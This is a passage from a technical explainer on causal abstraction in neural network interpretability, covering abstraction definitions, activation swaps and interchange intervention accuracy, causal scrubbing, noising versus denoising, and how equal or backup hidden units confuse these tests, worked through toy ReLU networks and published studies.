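This rule can miss the effect of an intervention on only some of the units merged into one variable. Setting h1 alone to 0 leaves X free to be 0 or 1, so the rule translates it as no intervention. But on the input (1,0,1), setting h1 to 0 changes the network's output from 1 to 0. Geiger and colleagues avoid this mismatch by translating only interventions on whole groups.

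A strong abstraction is a τ-abstraction with no restriction on the high-level interventions. Every intervention that sets any combination of the circuit's variables must have a counterpart in the network, and the equation must hold for all of them. A researcher therefore cannot defend a circuit by leaving out interventions that don't meet these conditions.

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction with separate groups. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Separate groups are essential for logic circuits because a claim about a gate includes its location in the network. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if there is no limit on how a map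 may recode a layer's activations.

These definitions are all-or-nothing, and a trained network will rarely satisfy one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the results of the two routes are. In their main example, El Niño, climate researchers had summarised detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific as two simple variables, one for each. The summary predicted the effects of wind on temperature usefully but not exactly. The ideal gas law is a more familiar example, since no real gas obeys it perfectly.

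To measure the fit, researchers have to choose:

- how to score the difference between two high-level states
- which interventions to include, and how much weight each one gets
- how to combine the scores, for example by taking the average or the worst case

These choices can change the verdict on the same network. Suppose we extend the map for X by giving (1,1) the value 1, the better of the two options. This adds eight comparisons to the original 32. The four with c = 1 agree and the four with c = 0 don't, so the circuit is right in 36 of 40 cases, or 90%. If we count only the worst case, as Beckers and colleagues do in one of their measures, the circuit fails completely. If we leave out (1,1), it is right in all 32 cases.

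Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, is an average over activation swaps. A score of 90% can mean small errors in many situations or total failure in a few, so the pattern of errors matters as much as the score.

### Does an abstraction predict real interventions?

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, object that a circuit can satisfy a definition of abstraction and still mislead people about what will happen when they act on the system. In their view, a causal model predicts nothing about the world until someone says which real actions count as which of its interventions. They call a model interventionally valid if its predictions are correct for every action that counts as one of its interventions.

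Suppose someone tests a model by setting a variable B to 5, and the result contradicts the prediction. A defender of the model can always reply that the experimenter must have disturbed something else, so the action wasn't an intervention on B. If only actions that produce the predicted result count as interventions, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements together force this circular definition of an intervention, so anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one of them.

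They then show that a τ-abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. The low-level model has a single variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and an experimenter can set it to any of them. The high-level model describes the same number with two binary digits:

| Number | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

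The high-level model treats the digits as two independent coin flips. Setting the number always sets both digits, and the models agree under these interventions, so the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

The high-level model also predicts that if someone sets only the second digit to 0, the first digit remains a fair coin flip. Suppose we say an action sets a variable whenever it forces that variable to a certain value. Then setting the number to 1 counts as setting the second digit to 0. But it also forces the first digit to be 0, so the prediction is wrong.

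Being a τ-abstraction isn't sufficient for valid predictions, and it isn't necessary either. In another of their examples, an outcome depends on the sum of two variables, and an experimenter can set either variable or both. The detailed model is invalid under the same reading, because setting both variables also counts as setting the first one, and the model then wrongly predicts that the second still varies. A model with only the sum and the outcome is valid, but it isn't a τ-abstraction of the detailed model.

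Their last point is that the map ω explains high-level interventions in terms of low-level ones, but doesn't explain which actions count as the low-level interventions. If explaining that takes a still more detailed model, the explanation never ends.

Jørgensen and colleagues themselves give the best reply to this regress for neural networks. They treat networks as an exception because a network is built to be a causal model, and its wiring is the causal graph. Setting h1 to 1 is an exact operation in a computer program and needs no further interpretation. They think most other applications have no level at which interventions are this exact.

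The digit example is also a weaker objection to constructive abstraction. It has one low-level variable for two high-level ones, so the two digits can't have separate groups of low-level variables, and no low-level intervention sets one digit by itself. The rule against overlap excludes this model for the same reason it excludes the AND-first circuit.

The groups don't remove every problem. Jørgensen and colleagues' second example uses constructive soft abstraction, a related definition that does include groups. In the example, an action sets one variable completely but changes only part of another variable's group. An observer who sees only the high-level variables takes it for an intervention on the first variable alone, and the model's prediction is wrong. In the example network, changing h1 without h2 would be a partial change of this kind. A researcher who can see every unit can detect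 the partial change, which isn't visible from the circuit alone.

The equation does test another kind of ambiguity. We can set X to 1 by setting the pair to either (1,0) or (0,1). The circuit doesn't distinguish between these settings, so the equation requires both to have the predicted effect. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because LDL and HDL have opposite effects.

The objection is strongest when people use a circuit to predict the effects of actions other than setting activations. Jørgensen and colleagues mention attempts to make a language model more honest, which could involve several training methods. It is unclear whether these methods are all the same intervention on "honesty", or what else each of them changes. Similarly, the XOR-first circuit correctly predicts what happens when we set h1 and h2 together to values they normally take, but it doesn't predict the effect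 of retraining the network on new examples, because retraining can change the weights that make h1 and h2 an XOR gate.

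## How do activation swaps test a proposed gate?

An activation swap, or interchange intervention, copies some of the activations from one run of a network into another run. The input to the receiving run is called the base, and the input to the supplying run is called the source. If a group of units carries a variable of a logic circuit, copying the group's activations should have the same effect as copying the variable's value in the circuit.

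### One swap, step by step

To test whether h1 and h2 together carry X = a XOR b, take (0,0,1) as the base and (1,0,0) as the source.

1. Run the network on the source and record the group. The pair (h1, h2) is (1,0).
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the group with the recorded values. Since h3 is 1 on the base, the hidden units are now 1, 0 and 1, and y = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1.
3. Make the same swap in the circuit. X is 1 on the source and c is 1 on the base, so the circuit returns 1 AND 1 = 1.
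4. Compare the outputs. Both are 1, so the circuit passes this swap.

The network normally outputs 0 on both inputs. It outputs 1 only when X from one input is combined with c from the other, so this swap is more informative than one that leaves the output unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. With (1,2,3) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source, replacing the base activation at that location with the source activation should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location had no effect, the network would still return 6.

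The choice of source determines what a swap can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate the parts that handle the landmark. Activations from an Italian version of the original locate the parts that track the language. Neither swap reveals parts that deal only with what its two sentences have in common.

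### Turning swaps into a score

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that the circuit predicts correctly:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[Net(b, G ← s) = Circ(b, X ← s)]

- The sum runs over the n tested pairs of a base b and a source s.
- Net(b, G ← s) is the network's answer on b when the group G has its activations from s.
- Circ(b, X ← s) is the circuit's answer on b when the variable X has its value from s.
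- The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

This version of IIA weights every base-source pair equally. Geiger and colleagues allow any weighting, so two researchers can get different scores for the same network and circuit. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

IIA compares only final answers, whereas the definition of causal abstraction compares complete states. So a circuit variable between the swapped group and the output could have the wrong value without lowering the score, as long as the final answer is right.

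### Swaps from several sources

Testing a circuit with several intermediate variables requires swaps that change more than one of them at once, each using its own source input. Hierarchical equality has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² combinations of base and source for swapping one of its two equality variables, and 81³ for swapping both from separate sources.

Geiger and colleagues work through a single-source case:

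- The base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False.
- The source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False.

If we copy the activations of the four units for the second pair from the source run into the base run, the network has a match in both pairs. It outputs True, as the circuit predicts.

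Many of these swaps are duplicates. Each group of four units takes only seven different activation patterns. When a swap overwrites both groups, the base no longer affects the answer, so the 81³ double swaps produce 7 × 7 = 49 different cases.

Swapping two units at once can expose errors that single swaps miss. Suppose five units each copy the input a, and the network outputs 1 when at least three of them are 1. A rival circuit outputs 1 only when at least four are 1. Changing one copy leaves either four ones or one, and both rules give the same output either way. If a is 1, changing two copies leaves three ones, so the network outputs 1 while the rival circuit outputs 0.

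### All 64 swaps on the example network

The example network has eight possible inputs, so there are 64 ordered pairs of base and source. The table gives the results for four groups, each aligned with X in the XOR-first circuit. The third column covers the 16 pairs where the circuit predicts that the swap will change the base's output. These are the pairs where c is 1 in the base and X differs between the two inputs.

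| Group aligned with X | All 64 pairs | 16 pairs with a predicted change | 48 pairs with no predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2} | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| {h1} | 52 | 8 | 44 |
| a unit with no effect | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| {h1, h2, h3} | 48 | 12 | 36 |

The pair {h1, h2} passes every time, as it must, because the XOR-first circuit is an abstraction of the network.

Swapping h1 alone leaves h2 at its base value, which causes 12 failures:

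- In six pairs, the source has a = 0 and b = 1, c is 1 on the base, and h2 is 0 there. X should become 1, but the source's h1 is 0, so the network outputs 0.
- In four pairs, the base is (0,1,1) and the source has a = b. X should become 0, but h2 is still 1, so the network outputs 1.
- In two pairs, the base is (0,1,0) and the source has a = 1 and b = 0. Both h1 and h2 are now 1, so the network outputs 1 even though c is 0.

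Unit h1, which is half a gate, has an accuracy of 52 out of 64 (81%), only four pairs more than a unit with no effect on the output. For example, h4 has a weight of 0, so swapping it never changes the network's answer. It still scores 48 out of 64 (75%), because the circuit's predicted answer stays the same for 48 of the pairs. The share of such pairs is the baseline for any IIA score.

The 16 pairs with a predicted change distinguish the unit with no effect (0 correct) from h1 (8) and the correct pair of units (16), but they aren't a sufficient test by themselves. Swapping the whole hidden layer gets 12 of them right, more than h1. Its main fault is that it also copies c from the source, and most of the resulting errors occur where the output should stay the same. A useful test therefore includes both swaps that should change the output and swaps that shouldn't, and reports the results separately.

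Researchers seldom run every possible pair on a large model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supplies a fixed set of alternative inputs for each original one. The result can also depend on the direction of the swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports swaps between questions whose answer options had different labels. When the source had digit labels and the base had the original labels, the model's answer moved to the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had digit labels, this happened in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly.

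### States that no input produces

*MIB* also gives the usual argument for swaps, that they set a component only to values it would actually take. Other interventions don't guarantee this. For instance, some researchers replace activations with their average. The average of (h1, h2) over the eight inputs is (0.25, 0.25), which no input produces. When c is 1, using this average makes y exactly 0.5, which is the threshold.

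A swap can still combine ordinary values into a state that never occurs. Suppose a finer circuit treats every hidden unit as a separate variable and computes the output as (h1 OR h2) AND h3. This circuit gives the right answer on all eight inputs, but it scores 62 out of 64 under swaps of h1 alone.

The two failures are the last two in the list above, both with the base (0,1,0). In each, the swap sets h1 to 1 while h2 is already 1 and h3 is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit predicts (1 OR 1) AND 0 = 0.

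Under the definition of causal abstraction, the disputed case where h1 and h2 are both 1 counts even if it never occurs on a real input. The finer circuit treats each unit as its own group, and each can be 0 or 1, so the circuit makes a prediction for every combination.

Other gates fit the real inputs equally well. If we replace the OR with XOR, the circuit still gets all eight inputs right. But it scores only 60 out of 64 when we swap h1, because it also fails when both units are 1 and c is 1. A majority gate fits every combination of the three units, because the output unit returns 1 exactly when at least two of them are 1.

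So the two failures should count against the claim that the output unit applies an OR and then an AND, but not against the claim that this formula summarises what the network does on its actual inputs. They also don't count against the XOR-first circuit, because swapping the pair as a whole creates only combinations of h1, h2 and h3 that some input also produces.

Unusual states can also produce passes. In two of the finer circuit's 62 successes, h1 and h2 are both 1 and the base is (0,1,1), and the network and the circuit both answer 1. A researcher who tested only bases with c = 1 would have given this circuit a perfect score. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this kind of problem a dormant behavioural change, where an intervention seems safe in one context and alters the output in another.

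They also prove that swaps of single units will eventually create unnatural states in most networks. For example, if the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r, a swap can combine the first unit's value at the rightmost point with the second unit's value at the topmost point. The combined state is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The only shape that avoids this is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the example network, the natural values of (h1, h2) are three corners of a square, and swapping h1 alone can produce the fourth.

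Setting activations outside their natural range is often harmless. For example, setting the pair to (0.5, 0.5) gives the same output as (1,0). This doesn't undermine a claim about how the pair affects the output, but it could mislead someone studying h1 alone. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm always depends on the claim being tested.

An intervention can mislead by giving the expected answer through a route the network never normally uses. In one constructed example, a small ReLU network adds the activations of three hidden units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is always 0 on natural inputs. A common way to push a network from one answer to another is to add the average difference between the classes. Doing this to two class-B states moved both into class A. One crossed through the first unit, which natural class-A inputs also use, but the other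 crossed only because the third unit switched on. A test that checks only final answers counts both as successes.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. They added pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt but could switch on during an intervention. Switching these pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

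On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones was worse than guessing at detecting interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those interventions produced activations that were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the others did.

Liu and Chen's own detector works further downstream, forcing later units back into the ranges seen in natural runs and measuring how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or better when a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. It was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as it is when h1 and h2 are both 1.

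In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring, but the check can easily miss unusual combinations of activity. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity, but only for a learned intervention that Liu and Chen deliberately kept away from the main signal. Methods that learn what to swap seem to need particular care. When planted pathways of the more visible kind were available, 81% to 100% of such a method's successes on the pronoun task went mostly through them.

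### Swaps that should change nothing

An ordinary swap tests whether the output changes as the proposed circuit predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes the converse test. If two activations are equivalent under a hypothesis, exchanging them should not change the network's behaviour.

The hypothesis permits two kinds of exchange:

- A group that carries a variable can take its activations from any input on which that variable has the same value.
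- A unit that the hypothesis calls unimportant can take its activation from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these exchanges as possible in the same run, choosing the inputs at random. In the XOR-first circuit, X and c are both 1 on the input (0,1,1). The pair can come from (1,0,0), where X is also 1, and h3 can come from (1,1,1), where c is also 1. The hidden units are then 1, 0 and 1, and y is still 1. Every permitted choice on every input leaves y unchanged in the same way.

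Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 alone carries X. Then h2 counts as unimportant, and its activation can come from a random input. The network keeps its original answer in 81.25% of cases (52 in 64). If the hypothesis is instead that a unit with no effect carries X, both h1 and h2 count as unimportant, and the share falls to 75% (48 in 64).

The two tests give the same result here because c varies independently of a and b. In both tests, h1 comes from one input and h2 from another, and the correct answer is X AND c.

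Causal scrubbing generally uses the circuit only to decide which inputs are equivalent, not to predict what should happen if X changes. So it can't tell a unit for "a and b differ" from one for "a and b are equal", because both divide the inputs the same way. It also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. And if every difference between inputs matters under a hypothesis, no real swaps are allowed, so the hypothesis passes without being tested.

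Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their score is 100% if the scrubbed model performs as well as the original and 0% if it does no better than with shuffled labels. They first claimed that three components pass the important information to the output, then added two claims about how those components work. The first claim combined with one of the added claims scored 88% or 84%, depending on which one they used, and all three together scored 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps and so have more chances to fail, which makes it risky to compare scores for explanations at different levels of detail.

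Researchers also studied how a two-layer language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in a text. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance, but the figure rose to 86% after they allowed information to travel by several more routes. Part of that rise may come from a weaker test, since every extra route reduces how much information the test can remove.

A hypothesis can score well and still be misleading. A network may use a rule of thumb together with other parts that suppress it when it doesn't apply. Researchers at Redwood Research note that a hypothesis that leaves out the suppressing parts can make the rule look more successful than it is. They suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis to see whether its score drops sharply.

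In a later review of the project, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that its main contribution was negative results. Causal scrubbing had made existing explanations look poor, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

### Removing and restoring a signal

Many studies start without a complete circuit and look for the parts of a network that matter to a task. They usually compare a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted one on which it doesn't. A swap can then go in either direction:

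- Removing a signal puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. This is also known as noising.
- Restoring a signal puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient. This is also known as denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why swapping clean activations into a corrupted run and swapping corrupted activations into a clean run aren't symmetric. Suppose both inputs to a gate are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

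| Gate | Remove one input (1,1 → 0,1) | Restore one input (0,0 → 1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
| OR | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |

Removing signals one at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Restoring them one at a time does the reverse.

The example network behaves as the first row describes. With (1,0,1) as the clean input and (0,0,0) as the corrupted one, removing either the pair {h1, h2} or h3 in the clean run changes y from 1 to 0, but restoring just one of them in the corrupted run leaves y at 0.

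Many automatic searches only remove signals, so they can miss one of an OR gate's inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a small model with an OR gate, and none found exactly the gate's two inputs. Its own method, ACDC, checks connections one by one and deletes those that seem unnecessary. It deletes the first input because the second keeps the output at 1. It then keeps the second because no other input would keep the output at 1. The order of the search determines which input is kept.

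Similarly, if researchers disable an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in a real language model, a backup head may take over its job, so the two act like the inputs of an OR gate. The backup usually compensates only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head still made a visible difference.

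Restoring signals can also miss components that matter. In one made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head passes on "Nobel", and a later unit combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the later unit brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already contains the head's contribution. The head therefore looks unimportant, even though removing it from the clean run would stop the model from producing "Prize".

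Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine both directions to identify gate types. They run a search once by removing signals and once by restoring them, then sort the connections:

- A connection found only by removing belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection found only by restoring belongs to an OR gate.
- A connection found by both belongs to an "ADDER", where each input makes its own contribution to a sum.

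One test of these labels used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For AND gates, removing one connection disturbed the output about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the AND gates joined components with different functions.

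The sorting depends on the two searches being equally strict. If one keeps many more connections than the other, it will pick up ADDER connections that the other misses, and the method will mislabel them as AND or OR. So Chen and colleagues have both searches keep about the same number of connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reused the method to study how language models change after their initial training.

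Chen and colleagues use 1 to mean that a connection carries its clean activation and 0 to mean that it doesn't, whatever those activations are. Their gate labels therefore don't mean quite the same thing as the gates in a logic circuit, and can depend on which input someone calls clean.

The example network shows this if we exchange the two earlier inputs, making (0,0,0) the clean input and (1,0,1) the corrupted one. The behaviour to preserve is now an output of 0. Removing the clean value of either the pair or h3 leaves the output at 0, so neither looks necessary. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the output back to 0, so each looks sufficient. Under the method's rules, X AND c is therefore now classified as an OR gate.

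Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture XOR. An XOR gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 or both are 0, and changing either input makes it output 1. A connection into the gate therefore has an effect in both directions, so the sorting rule would classify the gate as an ADDER.

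## How can we test whether two hidden units are equal?

In the simplest sense, two hidden units are equal if they have the same activation on every input. Researchers who call units equal often mean more than this, for example that the network doesn't need both. (This is separate from whether the inputs a and b are equal, which h1 and h2 detect together.) We can distinguish four claims about two units u and v.

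### Four meanings of "equal"

| Claim | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal activations | u = v on every input in the data | Record both units |
| Equal up to rescaling | u = s·v on every input, for one positive number s | Record both units and fit s |
| Equal effect on the output | On each input, setting only u to a value gives the same output as setting only v to that value | Set one unit at a time |
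| Interchangeable under intervention | Exchanging the two activations never changes the output, whatever values someone has given these or other units | Set units to different values, then exchange them |

The first two claims are about what the units compute from the input, and the last two are about how the rest of the network uses them. In the example network, h1 and h2 are interchangeable because the output unit gives them the same weight. But their activations differ, and so do their effects. On input (1,0,1), setting h1 to 0 changes y from 1 to 0, while setting h2 to 0 changes nothing.

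Rescaling matters because the size of a ReLU unit's activation is partly arbitrary. For any positive s, ReLU(s·z) equals s·ReLU(z). If we multiply the weights and bias going into h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, h1 takes the values 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, but the network computes the same function. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves more generally that if we know a hidden factor only through its downstream effects, we can't distinguish it from a relabelled copy. Simple extra conditions can narrow the possible relabellings to affine ones, which multiply by one constant and add another.

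To compare the effects of two hidden units u and v fairly, we have to set them to matching values. If u is always 10 times v, setting u to 10 corresponds to setting v to 1.

### Equal activations, different mechanisms

Take a network with one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden units that both copy it, so u = v = x. Its output is

o = v + K(u − v)

where K is a fixed number. Every input makes u − v equal to 0, so o = x whatever K is. The formula can also be written as K·u + (1 − K)·v, which shows that K and 1 − K are the outgoing weights of the two units.

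We can find K by intervening on the hidden units. When x is 0, setting only u to 1 makes the output K, setting only v to 1 makes it 1 − K, and setting both to 1 makes it 1.

- With K = 1, only u affects the output.
- With K = 0, only v does.
- With K = 1/2, each contributes half.

Other values are possible too. With K = 2, setting u to 1 gives 2 and setting v to 1 gives −1, so the two units have effects of opposite sign.

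These mechanisms give the same output for every input, but deleting u affects them differently. If K is 0, the output doesn't change, but if K is 1, it is stuck at 0. In a network this small, we could read K from the weights. In a deep network, u and v may reach the output along many paths, and interventions are usually the only practical way to find out which mechanism the network uses.

We can learn K from activation swaps only if we swap one unit's activation without the other's. Suppose the proposed circuit has a single variable X, which equals x and determines the output. If we align X with the group {u, v}, every swap passes whatever K is, because swapping both activations together is the same as swapping x. If we align X with u alone, all swaps pass only when K is 1.

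Causal scrubbing doesn't reveal K either, because if the hypothesis is that both units carry x, every exchange it permits leaves both activations unchanged. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of the general problem, in which the method can't distinguish between hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour.

Setting one unit at a time can also mislead us if one unit feeds the other. Suppose v is in a later layer and copies u. When we set u to 1, v also becomes 1, and the output is 1 for every K. To measure the effect of u alone, we have to hold v at its original value.

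Equal effects also don't guarantee that two units are interchangeable. Suppose the output is o = v + w(u − v), where w is a third unit that equals 1/2 on every input. Then u and v have equal effects in every ordinary run. But if we set w to 1, the output is just u, so swapping the activations of u and v when u is 1 and v is 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Backup units

Suppose we replace the output rule with o = max(u, v). This is a small change to the formula, since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v), and the output is still x on every input. But either unit can now produce an output of 1 even when the other is 0.

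| Output rule | x = 0, set u to 1 | x = 0, set v to 1 | x = 0, set both to 1 | x = 1, set u to 0 | x = 1, set v to 0 | x = 1, set both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| max(u, v) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When x is 1, removing u and v one at a time makes neither look important, as with the inputs of an OR gate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of methods based on what would have happened without a component.

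For max(u, v), u and v have equal effects, but when x is 1 both effects are zero, as they would be for two units with no connection to the output. Setting both units together distinguishes the two cases. We can also compare the joint change with the sum of the separate changes, where any difference is an interaction between the units. For o = v + K(u − v), the two are always equal. For max(u, v) with x = 1, the separate changes are 0 and 0, but the joint change is −1.

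Interactions also make it harder to measure a single unit's effect. Setting u to 1 raises max(u, v) by 1 if v is 0, but has no effect if v is already 1, so the result depends on v as well as u. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in activation patching generally, the standard estimate of one component's effect also contains interaction effects.

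A single swap score can hide all this. Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as 1, as in the example network, and we align X with u alone. There are four pairs of base and source, and both K = 1/2 and max(u, v) pass three of them:

- With K = 1/2, the failure has base 0 and source 1. The output is 1/2, which counts as 0, because the network now needs both units to be 1. It acts as an AND gate.
- With max(u, v), the failure has base 1 and source 0. The output stays at 1, because one unit is enough. The network acts as an OR gate.

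Both score 75%, yet the two networks use their equal units in opposite ways.

### The puzzle of the wrong cause

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that a valid abstraction can identify the wrong one of two equal variables as the cause. The detailed model has two inputs, X1 and X2, and an output, X5. X1 determines an intermediate variable, X3, which determines X5, and X2 has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0,0) and (1,1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

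The simpler model is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. In the post, Y1 takes its value from X2, Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5. On both inputs, all three variables have the right values. Interventions on the middle variable also agree. If we set X3 to 1 on the input (0,0), X5 becomes 1, just as Y3 becomes 1 when we set Y2 to 1 in the chain.

The chain therefore counts as an abstraction, but it implies that X2 causes the output, so on the input (1,0) it wrongly outputs 0 when the detailed model outputs 1. The author believes that the definition by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

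One reply was that the validity of an abstraction always depends on which inputs we consider. If an abstraction holds on a given list of inputs, someone can construct a second network that behaves identically on that list but breaks the abstraction on another input. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism even on the inputs where it holds.

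Another comment proposed making the condition "x1 = x2" part of the claim. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all typical inputs but fail on specially constructed ones. The commenter argued that explanations of typical behaviour are still useful if they state when they hold. The author replied that the condition would make the chain's predictions correct without making the chain a good explanation, because on (0,0) and (1,1) X1 still determines the output and X2 doesn't.

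Formally, the chain's claim is only about the value that X1 and X2 share. The map for Y1 takes the pair (x1, x2) and returns x2, but a map that returned x1 would give the same values on the two permitted inputs. So Y1 stands for the shared value, which does determine the output. The rejoinder would be right if the claim were about X2 alone, but reading Y1 that way is a mistake.

We can test that reading by changing X2 while leaving X1 alone. The output doesn't change, so the reading is false. A computer can run the network on (1,0) even if the data never contain such an input, but the condition x1 = x2 rules this test out. Under that condition, we can support a claim about the pair but can't establish which of the two variables is the cause.

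Beckers and Halpern had already described a similar case with two models. X2 copies X1 in the first, while each variable has its own independent source in the second. If the only permitted interventions are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first. Setting X1 alone in both models would distinguish them, because X2 would change with X1 only in the first. Their τ-abstraction rules out this false match because the map between the models' states (τ) determines the map between their interventions (ω).

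So a claim has to specify its interventions as well as its inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a swap score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. In one common design, each variable of the proposed circuit is swapped with probability p. If u and v each have their own variable, only trials that swap exactly one of them can reveal K. These make up 2p(1 − p) of all trials, or 18% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5. The same network and circuit can therefore get a better score when p is 0.1 than when p is 0.5.

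### Equal units that the circuit leaves out

Equal units can also cause problems when a circuit leaves one of them out. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) train networks to match a circuit's predictions under swaps. They state that the circuit is a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense if every swap of the aligned units gives the predicted output.

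Rohan Gupta disputes this on a project page for *InterpBench*, a collection of test networks he helped build. His counterexample is a network with two hidden units, only one of which is aligned with the circuit's variable. Every swap of the aligned unit's value gives the right output, but an intervention on the other unit flips the network's answer while the circuit's answer stays the same.

When the two units are equal, this is possible only with an unusual intervention. Suppose units n1 and n2 both copy x, the circuit outputs x, and the circuit's variable is aligned with n1. We write f(n1, n2) for the network's output.

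1. If every aligned swap passes, then f(s, b) = s for every source s and base b.
2. Swapping n2 instead gives f(b, s).
3. This is the same condition with the roles of s and b reversed, so f(b, s) = b, which is the normal output on the base.

No activation that n2 takes on another input can therefore flip the answer. The counterexample needs a value that n2 never normally takes. One network that works is

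o = n1 + ReLU(n2 − 1).

After an aligned swap, the network outputs s + ReLU(b − 1), which equals s because b is at most 1. But if x is 0 and we set n2 to 2, the network outputs 0 + ReLU(1) = 1, while the circuit still outputs 0.

This violates Beckers and Halpern's definition. The map does not depend on n2, so setting n2 translates to doing nothing, just as setting h1 alone did. The equation then holds only if setting n2 has no effect on the output, but here it does have one. The circuit is therefore not a strong abstraction, so it is not a constructive one either.

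Beckers and Halpern make the same point with an object in the earth's gravity. The detailed model contains the object's mass, speed and height, and the simpler one contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass still allows every combination of energies, given the right speed and height, so it also translates to no intervention in the simpler model. But if speed and height stay the same, changing the mass changes both energies.

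Gupta is therefore right about the definition. Whether the failure matters depends on the claim, since a value of 2 never occurs in an ordinary run. A network with a third hidden unit gives a more serious example. Let n1, n2 and n3 all copy x, and let

o = n1 + n2 − n3.

Swapping n1 gives s + b − b = s, so every aligned swap still passes. But swapping n2 alone gives b + s − b = s, when the output should have stayed at b. This time the failure involves only activations that the units normally take.

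The units n2 and n3 have equal activations and opposite effects, so they cancel out on every input. Changing x changes n2, and changing n2 alone changes n2 − n3, but changing x doesn't change n2 − n3. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* lists such broken causal chains as a second general problem, because researchers often build a causal graph by joining individual links.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives a related example in which the circuit computes 3x + 2. Only one of the network's three units belongs to the circuit. The network has perfect accuracy and the aligned unit passes its swap tests, but the other two units still affect the output. The remedy is to swap the units outside the circuit too and check that the output stays the same. *InterpBench* builds this into its training method.

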